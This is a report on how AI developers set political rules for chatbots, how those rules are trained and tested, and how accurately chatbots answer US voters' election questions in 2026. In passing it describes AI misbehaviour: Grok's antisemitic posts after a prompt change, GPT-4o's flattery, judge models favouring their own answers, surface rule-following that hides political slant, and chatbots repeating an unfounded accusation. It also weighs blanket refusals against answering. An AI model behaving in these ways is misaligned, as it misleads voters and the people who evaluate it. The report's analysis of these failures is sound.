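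The rule covers even a single letter because of the concern about scale. A model normally has access to only one conversation at a time, so it cannot distinguish an isolated letter from the first of a million. The company can see how much text an account generates, so it could in principle allow single letters and stop mass production through its usage policies. But a campaign could spread its requests over many accounts, and a refusal by the model applies to every account.

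A narrower rule would forbid exploiting weaknesses but allow honest appeals to groups. The model could write to pensioners about bus passes but would still refuse to write the letter to John. This rule fits the meaning of manipulation better, but the model would have to decide each time whether an appeal to pensioners' worries was honest. Williams and colleagues found that a grader model missed much of the subtler manipulation in their experiments, so a model could easily get these judgements wrong. Checking whether a request names a target group is much simpler.

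OpenAI's ban is therefore defensible as a cautious starting point. Placing it at root level is harder to justify, because OpenAI then cannot make an exception even for a campaign it has vetted. If the rule were at system level, OpenAI could make such exceptions, and developers and users still could not override it.

### Claude's constitution

Anthropic relies more on judgement than OpenAI does. Thezvi contrasts OpenAI's Model Spec, a set of principles and rules of action, with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution, and thinks the October 2026 update widened the difference.

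In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to influence people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence, demonstrations, good arguments, and appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant. A frightening but accurate description of what smoking does to the lungs would be acceptable. Techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or biases are not legitimate. Anthropic also says that if Claude would not be comfortable telling someone how it is influencing them, something has probably gone wrong. This test resembles Susser and colleagues' view of manipulation as hidden influence, but the ban on exploiting weaknesses also covers a guilt trip that the user can see.

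These standards apply to Claude's own sincere assertions, so it can write a persuasive essay on request without violating them. Anthropic wants Claude to decide separately whether to help a person manipulate someone else, by weighing the possible harm against the benefits. The constitution does not categorically ban messages for demographic groups. Claude would have good reason to refuse the letter to John, but could decide that a letter to pensioners about bus passes is harmless. Anthropic's usage policy may still forbid a campaign from requesting the second letter.

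According to Prem and Kshirsagar, Anthropic wants Claude to handle political topics by making the strongest case for most viewpoints if asked, presenting several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, and avoiding loaded terms and unsolicited persuasion. In practice, this is very close to OpenAI's default of objectivity.

Companies that build products on Claude can adjust this default, much as OpenAI's customers can, but Anthropic does not let them direct Claude to manipulate users against those users' interests. The consultant's fake voting assistant would therefore violate the constitution more clearly than the Model Spec, while a party's openly partisan chatbot could comply with both. The protection works only if Claude recognises that the instruction amounts to manipulation, which may be difficult when the system prompt only tells it to stress A's strengths.

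### What campaigns may now do

OpenAI's position on campaign work appears to have changed during 2026. In October 2025, OpenAI said its usage policies prohibited political campaigning and lobbying, including producing political messages at scale. The model was still supposed to write a speech for a candidate, even though the candidate's campaign would have broken the usage policy by asking for it.

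By June 2026, OpenAI's plans for the US midterm elections contained a narrower ban, on "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, and suggested that other uses by campaigns were acceptable. Tech Policy Press pointed out that the formal policy still prohibited any use for political campaigning. In October, Prem and Kshirsagar described OpenAI as supporting campaigns' use of its products for work that a person directs, while prohibiting scaled campaign content, microtargeting and automated distribution. OpenAI does not accept political adverts in this election cycle.

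A campaign can therefore probably use ChatGPT to draft a speech, a press release or a general leaflet that its staff then edit. It cannot have the model produce thousands of personalised messages or send them automatically. Neither account establishes whether OpenAI has since removed the broader ban from its formal policy, so a careful campaign would check the current text first.

The meaning of "scaled" is also uncertain. OpenAI is presumably more concerned about the automated production of many texts than about one leaflet copied for 20,000 households, but its ban covers distributing messages as well as creating them. A campaign worker who directs every line of a letter to pensioners would satisfy the requirement for human direction, but if the root rule still reads as it did in October 2025, the model should still refuse to help persuade pensioners as a group.

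Prem and Kshirsagar and Tech Policy Press also compared what other companies publish:

| Company | Published rules on campaign material |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Supports human-directed campaign work; prohibits scaled content, microtargeting and automated distribution |
| Anthropic | Prohibits automated campaign messages, personalised targeting, synthetic media and vote solicitation |
| Google | Requires election advertisers to verify themselves and disclose realistic synthetic content |
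| Meta | No election policy for its Meta AI assistant or Muse Spark model; prohibits disinformation made with its Llama models |
| xAI | No election policy for its chatbot, Grok |

Read literally, Anthropic's ban on soliciting votes could cover a leaflet that ends with "Vote for me on Tuesday". The company probably doesn't intend this, because Tech Policy Press reports that it also tests how Claude responds to legitimate election-related requests. A published example of an acceptable leaflet would help campaigns more than the general term does.

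Google says its tools should give reliable, neutral political information with a range of perspectives. But its election statement focuses on advertising, search and YouTube, and does not discuss specific safeguards against deceptive content made with Gemini. Meta's statement covers Instagram, Facebook and WhatsApp, but not the company's AI assistant.

X, the social network where many people use xAI's chatbot Grok, has a policy on misleading election posts, but Prem and Kshirsagar found it unclear whether the policy covers what Grok writes. The San Francisco Standard, as cited by Tech Policy Press, reported that Grok readily endorses candidates. An unprompted endorsement by ChatGPT would break OpenAI's published default. Without a comparable rule from xAI, outsiders cannot tell whether the company intends Grok to endorse candidates.

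## How written rules become model behaviour

Chan points out in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that developers write documents such as the Model Spec mainly for human readers, and that a model may not have access to them while it answers a user. A company therefore has to train each rule into the model, put it in the system prompt, or both, and then test whether the model follows it.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) includes the rule that Claude should avoid giving users unsolicited political opinions. Someone who asks what rent control does to rents should get the evidence but no advice on how to vote.

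### Character training

Anthropic teaches this rule partly through character training, a form of post-training that rewards a model for answers that fit a written list of traits. Anthropic's *Claude’s Character* (2024) describes how the company did this for Claude 3. Applied to the rule on opinions, the steps look like this (the rent-control example is invented):

1. **Researchers write a trait in the first person.** In one that Anthropic has used since early 2024, Claude discusses controversial topics such as abortion and gun control "without expressing personal opinions or taking sides".
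2. **Claude writes messages that users might send**, such as "What would rent control do to rents in my city?"
3. **Claude writes several answers to each message**, with the traits in its instructions. One answer sets out the research on tenants' savings and on housing supply. Another does the same but adds that the city should vote no.
4. **Claude ranks the answers** by how well they fit the traits, and places the one without the voting advice higher.
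5. **Anthropic trains a preference model on the rankings** and uses it to reward Claude's answers in reinforcement learning, much as in RLHF.

The tendency to hold back opinions is then part of the model's weights, so Claude no longer needs the text of the trait. People don't rate the answers, but researchers closely check how each trait changes the model's behaviour.

Users' ratings aren't used in these rankings, so Claude doesn't earn this reward by winning users over. But any blind spot in Claude's judgement affects the rankings. If Claude doesn't notice that an answer leaves out the best argument for rent control, the rankings can't train the preference model to score that answer lower.

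### When a trait goes further than the rule

The rule covers only unsolicited opinions, while the trait also covers opinions a user asks for. Under another trait, Claude aims to give answers that nobody could use to identify it as conservative or liberal.

This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's 2024 argument against training a model to say that it has no political opinions. Anthropic reasoned that models pick up leanings during training, so the denial would make them seem more objective than they are. It preferred models that are honest about their leanings. The two positions don't strictly conflict, because Claude can decline to share a view without denying that it has one. Still, users have little chance of discovering any leaning that remains in a model trained to reveal none. Such a leaning could show in a slanted choice of studies, which is harder to find and penalise than a sentence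 such as "vote no".

A trait can also affect behaviour in cases its writers did not intend. In another of Anthropic's examples, Claude believes it is not its place to push people to challenge their perspectives. If Claude took this too far, it would be less inclined to correct the renter who wrongly thinks that Measure 4 would abolish her rent cap. Anthropic separately asks for factual accuracy, and says that traits should nudge Claude's behaviour rather than act as rules it never deviates from.

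Anthropic gives examples of the traits but not the full list. It also doesn't disclose how many conversations it trains on or how much the trait score counts against other rewards. Its detailed description dates from 2024, calls the process experimental and says the traits are regularly revised. *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) confirms that Anthropic still uses character training for political neutrality. *Claude’s Constitution* says that it also plays a crucial role in training, but that Claude may not always live up to it. Outsiders can therefore understand the method but can't tell how strongly Anthropic trained any particular rule.

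### Training on the Model Spec

OpenAI's rules make objectivity the default. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains how the company writes its rules but deliberately leaves out how it trains them into models. OpenAI calls the Model Spec "an interface, not an implementation" because the training method may change while the desired behaviour stays the same.

The company mentions one technique, deliberative alignment, which its researchers described in December 2024. They gave a reasoning model (one that works through a problem in text before answering) requests along with the relevant safety rules, and had it reason about how the rules applied. A grader model, also given the rules, selected the good examples. The researchers then trained the model on these examples with the rules removed, so that it learned to recall the rules unprompted. Finally, they used reinforcement learning,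 with a grader scoring answers against the rules.

That work dealt with safety rules, such as those on helping with crimes. OpenAI does not say whether it teaches political objectivity the same way, but it says different kinds of behaviour often need different techniques. It also does not disclose the training data or the weight each rule receives.

OpenAI is more forthcoming about why its models do not fully follow the Model Spec:

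- **Training lags behind the text.** OpenAI usually aims to write the rules up to three months ahead of what its models do.
- **Training can teach the wrong thing by accident**, as the GPT-4o update did with flattery.
- **Training cannot cover every situation** that real users create.
- **A model can give the right answers for the wrong reasons.** It might learn to avoid phrases such as "I believe" instead of learning not to take sides. It would then pass a simple test on rent control, but could still present one side's case as settled fact.

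Some failures come from the rules themselves. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) uses questions that force a model to choose between two values, and finds that strong disagreement between models is linked to contradictions and gaps in the Model Spec. Anthropic gives the example of an internet company that asks whether to charge low-income communities less. Claude Opus 4 argued strongly for lower prices, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 stressed profitability. The company had asked for advice, so neither model volunteered an opinion, but each took a side on a question that divides political parties. More training on the rule against volunteering opinions would not settle which answer is right.

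### Political instructions in the system prompt

Anthropic repeats its political rules in the system prompt that opens every conversation on Claude.ai, its own chat service. The company says this can substantially change Claude's answers but is not foolproof.

The Claude.ai prompt doesn't apply to products that other companies build on Claude. When Anthropic compared Claude's political even-handedness with that of other models in 2025, it tested Claude with this prompt, so Claude's good scores don't show how much of its even-handedness came from training. A newspaper that builds a voting guide on Claude would have to write its own political instructions and test the result.

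### What changed in Grok's instructions

An incident at xAI in 2025 shows how much a system prompt can change a chatbot's political output. On 14 May, Grok began answering unrelated posts on X with remarks about an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said that someone had changed the bot's prompt without authorisation, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and monitor the bot around the clock.

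In July, an update gave Grok instructions to tell it like it is, not to worry about offending "politically correct" people, and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. Grok then posted antisemitic comments and praised Hitler. xAI apologised and said the instructions had led Grok to put engaging replies ahead of its values and to echo hateful posts in the same thread. The update was live for about 16 hours. xAI removed the code responsible and said the underlying language model was not the cause.

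Chan attributes the July posts to an unauthorised change to the system prompt. xAI gave that explanation for the May incident, but said the July posts came from a faulty update of its own. Chan also notes that xAI's risk management framework of 20 August 2025 described no measures to prevent unauthorised prompt changes, even though the company had promised a review process in May.

The May incident is clearer evidence than the July one that a prompt can change a model's behaviour. In May, the new instruction concerned a political topic and Grok then raised one when nobody had asked, whereas in July users' posts also contributed. A prompt can only bring out behaviour that the model's weights make possible, so another model might not have followed the same instructions. Both explanations come from xAI, and outsiders could not rerun the events to check them.

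A prompt change affects every new conversation immediately, and the company can quickly undo it. After the GPT-4o update, for example, OpenAI could change the system prompt faster than it could restore the older model. Behaviour trained into the weights takes longer to change and remains when someone edits or deletes the prompt. It is also harder to inspect, because even someone with access to the weights can't read a political leaning directly from them, as they could read an instruction in a prompt.

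Publishing the prompt helps only if the published text is the one in use. Chan suggests that developers could eventually use hardware-signed attestation, a kind of cryptographic proof, to let outsiders check this. OpenAI promises never to use system messages in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise objectivity. This promise would rule out a deliberate campaign by the company, but not an employee's unauthorised edit or a careless instruction like xAI's in July.

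### SpecEval: testing models against their developers' rules

Before release, a developer can test the rule on opinions by sending the model many questions like the one about rent control and having a grader model flag unrequested advice. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) used a similar method from outside the companies to test 16 models from six developers, using rules that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published.

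The researchers split the three documents into 118 statements, each containing one rule. For each statement, GPT-4.1 proposed situations in which a model might break the rule and wrote prompts for them. It then answered the prompts and graded its own answers from 1 to 5. The scores guided the next round of prompts, and after three rounds the researchers kept 20 prompts per statement, 2,360 in all. They chose prompts that would draw out both good and bad answers, so the results do not estimate how often a model breaks the rules in everyday use.

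Each of the 16 models then answered the prompts. Judge models received the rule, with examples of good and bad answers, and decided whether each response complied. The main measure, "three-way consistency", is the share of answers that the developer's own model judges compliant with the developer's rules. Anthropic scored 81.6%, OpenAI 75.9% and Google 64%.

GPT-4.1 averaged 79% on OpenAI's rules but scored lower on the rule against targeted political manipulation. OpenAI's models did comparatively well at presenting varied political opinions. With 20 prompts per rule, one answer changes the score for that rule by five percentage points, so the lower manipulation score is a reason to investigate further but not a reliable failure rate.

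The figures are a poor basis for ranking the companies. Each company faced different rules, and Ahmed and colleagues had to expand Anthropic's and Google's statements and add examples to them. Google's rules came from Sparrow, a research chatbot from 2022, and Chan says it is unclear whether they still apply to the company's models. Two judges' scores for the same model on the same rules could also differ by more than nine points, which is more than the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI.

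### What it means when rule, model and judge agree

Ahmed and colleagues present three-way consistency as a minimum. If a developer's own model judges that its answer breaks the developer's rules, then the answer, the judgement or the wording of the rule needs fixing, but the score does not show which.

In one test, a user asked for CPR instructions for an unconscious friend while waiting for an ambulance. The models gave the steps, which might have saved a life, but all the judges marked this as a violation because OpenAI's rule on preventing imminent harm required a disclaimer and only generic advice. The rule on political manipulation could lower scores in a similar way, because its wording also seems to cover honest appeals to groups such as pensioners.

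High agreement can also mislead, because a model may make the same mistake when judging answers as when writing them. Suppose a model puts a political opinion into 20 of 100 answers but, as a judge, flags only 10 of them. If it passes all the others, its score is 90%, although only 80 answers follow the rule. A judge model from another company may help, but it could miss the same opinions if both models learned from similar text.

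Using human judges does not easily solve the problem either. Ahmed and colleagues asked three paid annotators to judge whether 60 answers complied with OpenAI's rules. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is complete. The values for the three pairs of annotators were 0.23, 0.01 and −0.02. The researchers attribute the low values partly to the large majority of compliant answers, which pushes kappa down. The model judges agreed with the annotators at least as well as the annotators agreed with one another, but that is a very low standard. Even perfect agreement would not show that a rule is good, because a chatbot could comply fully with a rule that left voters poorly informed.

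### Newer tests of adherence

Developers have since replaced the models in SpecEval, which included GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) reports OpenAI's own tests of later models on 596 prompts covering 225 clauses of the Model Spec. GPT-5 Thinking graded each answer five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and an answer passed if its median grade was 6 or 7.

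GPT-4o complied with 72% of the prompts, GPT-5 Thinking with 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking with 87%. Guo and Wolfe think that most of the progress is real, but that part of it comes from testing older models against rules written after those models were trained. They also warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, since the prompts aren't weighted by importance or by how often such requests occur.

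This test is better protected than SpecEval against misreadings like the one about CPR. Each prompt comes with a short note on what compliance means in that case, and people checked the notes against sample answers. But the notes also make the score depend more on what OpenAI's staff think the rule means. GPT-5 Thinking was both the grader and the highest scorer, and Ahmed and colleagues had found that GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash slightly favoured their own answers.

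The test covers any one political rule thinly, with fewer than three prompts per clause on average, and Guo and Wolfe themselves call it a low-resolution view. Outsiders may not even be able to tell whether a particular principle has its own test. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) matches OpenAI's test prompts to codes printed in the Model Spec, but some principles have no code.

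### Why rules can fail in long conversations

A model that almost always follows a rule can still break it over a long conversation. If each answer has a 1% chance of containing an unrequested political opinion, and the chances are independent, a conversation with 50 answers has about a 39% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.99⁵⁰).

The chance may also rise as the conversation continues. A model bases each answer on all the text before it, including its own earlier answers, and the system prompt becomes a smaller part of that text. The user also reveals more about her politics, which gives a sycophantic model more to agree with. She might ask for the evidence on rent control, then which study is stronger, then which policy the chatbot would choose if it had to. Each answer responds to a question, so perhaps none is unsolicited, yet together they amount to voting advice.

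In an August 2025 statement about users in distress, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long interactions because parts of the safety training may degrade. The evidence on elections is less direct. In its April 2026 tests, Anthropic sent its models 600 separate election-related requests, half of them harmful. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to 100% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%. In simulated conversations where someone tried to build an influence operation step by step, the figures fell to 94% and 90%. These conversations involved different and probably harder tasks, so their length may explain only part of the drop. The conversations also tested resistance to misuse, not whether Claude volunteers opinions.

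Many published tests would miss a gradual failure. In its 2025 test of political even-handedness, Anthropic judged one answer to one short prompt at a time. Guo and Wolfe used short conversations and list longer ones as future work. OpenAI tried a more realistic check before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking. It took real conversations that users had held with GPT-5.2 Thinking, removed identifying details, had the new model rewrite the last answer, and labelled the results automatically. This shows how the new model behaves after a realistic exchange, but because the older model wrote all the earlier answers, it cannot show whether the new one would have drifted into giving political opinions by itself.

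## Answering voters' questions accurately

A chatbot that expresses no political opinions can still cause someone to miss their chance to vote by giving the wrong deadline. Training on a written rule does little to prevent this, because election dates and procedures change after training ends. Companies therefore connect their chatbots to other sources of election information. In 2026, several research groups tested how often voters get a correct answer.

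### Four ways to handle the same question

Suppose a voter in Pennsylvania asks for the last day to request a mail-in ballot for the midterm elections of 3 November 2026. The correct answer is a week before the election, 27 October. Her chatbot could respond in any of the four ways that Prem and Kshirsagar distinguish:

- **Insert data from a trusted source.** The system looks up the deadline in a database that election specialists maintain. The voter gets the date at once, provided that the database covers her question and the system looks up the right state and election.
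- **Answer neutrally.** The model writes its own answer, perhaps after a web search, without favouring a side. This works for almost any question, but neutrality doesn't make a date correct.
- **Redirect.** The chatbot sends her to an official or nonpartisan site. She gets the best available information if she follows the link, and nothing if she doesn't.
- **Refuse.** The chatbot can't mislead her about the date, but she still doesn't know it and may ask a worse source.

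When an AI system refers voters to other sources, the referral's usefulness depends on how clearly it directs them to the right one. *AI and Elections*, a study by States United, a US organisation that works on elections, happened to record a change in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above ordinary search results. In late January 2026, the summaries for election questions averaged about 225 words and cited 3.7 sources. From 2 February, many consisted of a nine-word line and a list of about ten links. These gave voters more sources but did not explain which one had the official answer.

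### From refusing to answering

In December 2023, Google said it would stop Gemini from answering some election questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI doesn’t have all the answers* (2024). Through the 2024 campaign, Gemini generally restricted such answers and sent people to resources from Democracy Works, a nonpartisan organisation that supplies voting information. Microsoft's Copilot and OpenAI also declined election questions and referred users elsewhere, according to *Voter’s Helper*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Perplexity, an AI search company, instead opened an election hub, which made mistakes in candidate profiles and mishandled write-in candidates. Perplexity later fixed many of the errors.

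OpenAI's refusals can't have been complete. Heesoo Jang of the University of Massachusetts Amherst and her colleagues examined 107 election answers that the free version of ChatGPT gave on 25 October 2024. Nearly 10% were inaccurate, and some still listed Joe Biden as a presidential candidate, as Jang explained in WAMC's *UMass researcher, colleagues tackle AI-produced election misinformation in new study* (2026).

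By 2026, Google had lifted the general restriction on Gemini. Prem and Kshirsagar suggest that companies may be more willing to answer because they believe they have found a workable way to be neutral. They describe these arrangements for the midterms:

| Company | Voting procedures | Live results |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Information from Democracy Works in ChatGPT's answers | Vote counts from the Associated Press |
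| Anthropic | A banner that links to TurboVote, a Democracy Works service | Web search and links to authoritative sources |
| Google | Links to Democracy Works, and a public data service on local elections | Associated Press results, and Google Search for Gemini |
| xAI | A link to a voter-information site, which Grok began to show in 2024 | No published policy |
| Meta | No published policy for its AI assistant | No published policy |
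| Microsoft | No published policy for Copilot | No published policy |

Live results are the easiest case for inserted data. State and local election offices count the votes, and the Associated Press, a news agency, compiles their counts, so a chatbot can take the numbers from one source. Questions about who is ahead before election day are harder. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* describes research that found chatbots often answered these questions with odds from betting sites such as Polymarket and Kalshi. Those odds reflect what gamblers expect, and a voter could easily mistake them for a poll.

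There is some evidence that trusted data also helps voters choose candidates. Stanford's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes an AI voter guide built on data from Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan encyclopedia of US elections. In a 2024 experiment with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas, people who used the guide reported a closer match between their policy preferences and their chosen candidates than people who used their own preferred source of information. They also rated the guide as accurate, but that is weaker evidence, because people who need a voter guide are unlikely to be able to spot its errors.

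### What a banner can do

Anthropic's banner appears on Claude.ai when a user asks about registration, polling places, election dates or ballot information. Anthropic first used such banners in 2024 and plans a similar one for Brazil's elections. The banner is separate from the model's answer, so it is correct even when the answer is wrong. States United recommends that other companies use banners too, for this reason and because a banner stays in place when the format of answers changes.

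The banner doesn't correct a wrong answer beside it. If Claude tells the Pennsylvania voter that she has until 3 November, she may see no reason to click the banner. Anthropic reports where the banner leads but not how many people click it, so its effect on voters is unknown.

### Searching the web before answering

A model with web search can look up facts newer than its training data, but it has to trigger the search itself. Anthropic tested how often its models do this, using more than 200 questions about the US midterms, each worded three ways, for a total of over 600 prompts. The questions covered candidates, voting procedures, polls, dates and important races. Claude Opus 4.7 searched the web on 92% of the prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 95%.

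Anthropic's test counted searches and did not check the answers, so it doesn't fully support the company's conclusion that people who ask about the midterms consistently get up-to-date information. When ISD put voters' questions to Sonnet 4.6 in June 2026, with web search available, only 64% of the English answers were accurate and complete. The two tests used different questions and settings, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but a model can search often and still give many poor answers.

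An answer can go wrong at several points:

- **The model doesn't search.** In ISD's test, only a third of the answers without any citation were complete, and fewer than one in ten of those in Spanish. ISD thinks the models had probably not searched in these cases.
- **The search finds an old rule.** If an Arizona official can't verify the signature on a mail ballot, the voter has a few days to confirm it. A temporary law sets this period at five calendar days for 2026, but every model except Gemini gave the older limit of five business days in at least some answers.
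- **The model oversimplifies the rule.** An Ohio question asked whether someone who had missed the deadline for reporting a new address could still vote. Seven of 12 answers were wrong or outdated, often because the models named the wrong polling place or exaggerated what happens to a ballot cast there.
- **The cited page doesn't support the answer.** In a study for The New York Times, which States United cites, this happened in 37% to 56% of Google's AI Overviews, depending on the model. The questions were general ones, not about elections.
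- **Somebody wrote the page for chatbots to find.** Campaigns and influence operations now produce such text, in the hope that chatbots will repeat it.

In Arizona, all the models did fairly badly, with only 23 percentage points between the best and worst. ISD infers that current information was hard to find online, which election officials could fix by removing old pages. In Ohio, by contrast, accuracy ranged from 30% to 83%, so some models evidently made much better use of the available information.

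The two most accurate models gave very different numbers of citations, so the number doesn't help a voter tell a good answer from a bad one. GPT-5.5 gave the fewest, 867 in all, and 95% of them were to government sources. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave 2,648, and 38% of them were to government sources.

### ISD's 2,400 answers

ISD published the most detailed of the 2026 studies. Its researchers asked six models 20 questions about each of ten states, in English and in Spanish, which produced 2,400 answers. Fifteen of the 20 were ordinary voters' questions, and current and former election officials helped check that they were realistic. The other five were leading questions based on false or misleading claims.

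For each ordinary question, the researchers compiled a full answer from official sources. A language model then flagged possible faults in the chatbots' answers, and seven analysts sorted the answers into categories. An answer was "incomplete" if its core was correct but a voter who followed it could still fail, for example because it left out a required step.

In English, 71% of the answers to ordinary questions were accurate and complete. Another 16% were incomplete or unclear, 6% were outdated and 6% were inaccurate. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave election day as 4 November. Several answers suggested that anyone may return another voter's ballot, but in some states doing so is a crime in some circumstances.

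GPT-5.5 did best, with 89% of its English answers accurate and complete, followed by Gemini 3.5 Flash with 84%. Grok 4.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Muse Spark all scored between 61% and 66%. Each model answered 150 of these questions once, so chance could move a score by about eight points either way. The gap between the top two and the rest is too large to be due to chance, but the other four can't be reliably ranked.

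In Spanish, the share of accurate and complete answers fell to 55%. Most of the drop came from missing details, although the Spanish answers were at least as long as the English ones. When voters asked whether they could vote by mail, 42% of the Spanish answers were complete, 35 percentage points lower than in English. Literal translation caused some of the confusion, for instance between a polling place and a county election office. Nothing in these answers would have shown a Spanish speaker that the English version contained more.

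The wording of a question also affects how complete the answer is. Utah asks mail voters to write four digits of an identification number on the ballot, but a ballot without them still counts if the signature matches. When researchers asked chatbots about this rule directly, ten of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. When they asked broader questions about voting by mail, only nine of 36 answers mentioned the digits, and four of those nine explained the check. Voters who don't know about a rule can't ask about it directly, so tests that use only precise questions will probably overestimate how well chatbots serve them.

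### Other studies and their error rates

Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG), a nonprofit that studies democracy, is continuously testing seven AI products with real questions from voters. NPR reports that in the October 2026 data, 13.9% of answers on voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. Claude gave wrong or outdated voting information about one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. Across all topics, including candidates and polls, 5.1% of answers contained a clear factual error.

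Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI models, reported a far higher figure. Almost 40% of election answers from eight models contained at least one factual error, according to the news agency AFP. Gemini 3.6 Flash got the Pennsylvania deadline wrong, telling a voter that she could request a mail-in ballot until election day. Claude attributed someone else's past career as a school superintendent to a North Carolina congressman.

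Researchers at the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, posed as people who sympathised with election conspiracy theories and kept questioning the chatbots' replies. Lawrence Norden, who co-wrote the study, told Hendrix (2026), in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, that every chatbot disputed every theory. But 32.5% of the replies contained a factual error and 34.7% had a problem with a citation, according to Mundo Now's *Voters Turn to AI Ahead of 2026 Elections* (2026). Many of the broken links led to government pages that the current administration had taken down.

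States United found the fewest errors. In autumn 2025, 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's contained an error. In January and February 2026, it found no errors in 402 responses.

| Study | Main subject of the questions | What counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| States United, early 2026 | Basic voting questions and candidates, three states | Any verifiable false claim | 0% |
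| ISD, English | Voting procedures, ten states | Outdated or inaccurate | 12% |
| ISD, English | The same | Outdated, inaccurate or incomplete | 29% |
| IFPG, October | Voting logistics | Outdated or inaccurate | 13.9% |
| Brennan Center | Conspiracy theories | At least one factual error | 32.5% |
| Forum AI | Candidates and voting logistics | At least one factual error | Almost 40% |

### Why the rates differ so much

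The results vary partly because the questions differed. ISD chose states with lawsuits, past controversies or recent changes in the law, where outdated answers are most likely. States United asked simpler questions, such as when the general election is.

Whether a study counts faulty answers or false claims probably matters as much. Brennan and Forum AI counted an answer as faulty if anything in it was wrong, and a long answer has more claims that could be wrong. Suppose each factual claim has a 2% chance of being false. An answer with five claims then contains an error about 10% of the time, and an answer with 25 claims about 40% of the time (1 − 0.98²⁵), even though the chatbot is equally reliable on each claim.

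A false claim also isn't always important. The congressman's invented career could mislead voters about him but wouldn't stop them from voting. IFPG's 5.9% is a better guide than Forum AI's 40% to the risk that someone loses their chance to vote.

States United's 0% has the opposite weakness. Many of Google's responses in that round were bare lists of links, which made no claims that could be false. ChatGPT wrote full answers and made no verifiable errors, but it left declared candidates out of 88.9% of its answers about who was running for governor and mentioned the state's election website in only 39.4% of its responses. Other studies would have marked some of these answers as failures. The two rounds also covered different questions and states, so the fall from about 8% to zero doesn't measure progress precisely.

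Average accuracy also depends on which models are tested. IFPG found that accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question, and that Claude and Copilot together produced three-quarters of the clear errors. An average that includes both will look worse than one for ChatGPT alone, and it won't reflect most voters' experience, since most people ask only one chatbot.

Finally, someone has to decide what counts as an error. ISD's analysts used prepared answers and then rechecked a sample of 300. The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* reports that Forum AI used its own AI model, built with advice from experts, to grade answers in an earlier study of four chatbots in May 2026. That study found errors in nearly 36% of election answers. Forum AI also said in May that 90% of election answers failed, but that much-repeated figure is not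 an error rate because it includes partisan lean and poor choice of sources.

### The objection about programming interfaces

Researchers often send their questions through an application programming interface (API), which lets software query a model directly. This makes it practical to collect thousands of answers, but the model may run without the system prompt, filters and banners that the company uses in its own app.

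In early 2024, the AI Democracy Projects brought together more than 40 election officials, journalists and academics to rate five AI models' answers to 26 questions. They judged more than half of the answers inaccurate, though all five models are now long out of date. AP's *Chatbots' inaccurate, misleading responses about U.S. elections* reports that Meta called the findings "meaningless" because the public would not use its model that way. Meta told CBS News that when it tried the same prompts in its consumer product, most responses pointed to official sources, according to *AI chatbots are serving up wildly inaccurate election information, new study says*.

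Anthropic raised the same objection to IFPG's results in 2026, saying that some of Claude's key safeguards may not have been active. According to NPR, IFPG replied that it had compared Claude's answers through the API with those on the website and found them similar. This is the right kind of check, but it was internal and NPR gives no figures from it.

If IFPG's comparison is sound, Claude's text is about as accurate on the website as through the API. But the website also shows a banner, and some people who read a wrong deadline will follow its link and find the right one. A test that scores only the text does not measure this benefit. ISD accepts that its results may not fully reflect Anthropic and OpenAI's work with Democracy Works, partly because it collected its data in June and partly because it used APIs.

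However, consumer products don't necessarily give better answers. ISD had to test Muse Spark by hand in Meta's own chatbot, and the model had the lowest accuracy of the six. API results also matter because other companies build products on the API. A newspaper's voting guide that runs on Claude would have no TurboVote banner unless the newspaper added one.

The companies could settle much of the argument by testing the accuracy of their own apps and publishing the results, since they can run thousands of questions far more easily than outsiders can.

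### False claims that are only hours old

Chatbots now deal well with familiar election myths. When asked leading questions in ISD's test, the models refuted the false claim 91% of the time in English and 89% in Spanish, and affirmed it only 1% and 2% of the time. They did better on specific accusations about past elections, which journalists had checked in detail, than on vaguer worries. Five of the six models failed, in at least one language, to refute a claim about ballot harvesting (collecting other people's ballots) in North Carolina.

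New falsehoods are harder to check because a search may find only the pages that spread them. In late October 2026, a video appeared to show a former student accusing James Talarico, a candidate for the US Senate in Texas, of sexual misconduct. AFP's fact-checkers found that the accusation was unfounded and that someone had probably altered the clip with AI. The video had features typical of a Russian disinformation campaign.

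NewsGuard, a company that tracks disinformation, asked AI tools about the allegation, and Google's AI Overview, Gemini and Copilot all repeated it. AFP ran its own test after fact-checkers had widely debunked the allegation, and the tools cited the fact-checkers. Google said its systems had updated quickly, and Microsoft said little reliable information had existed when NewsGuard asked.

Microsoft's explanation is plausible, but it also describes the fault. When reliable information is scarce, a chatbot can say that it has found an accusation but no confirmation. McKenzie Sadeghi, an editor at NewsGuard, told the columnist Oppenheimer that chatbots now tend to avoid saying "I don't know". They used to decline questions about recent events, which annoyed users but would have protected Talarico in those first hours.

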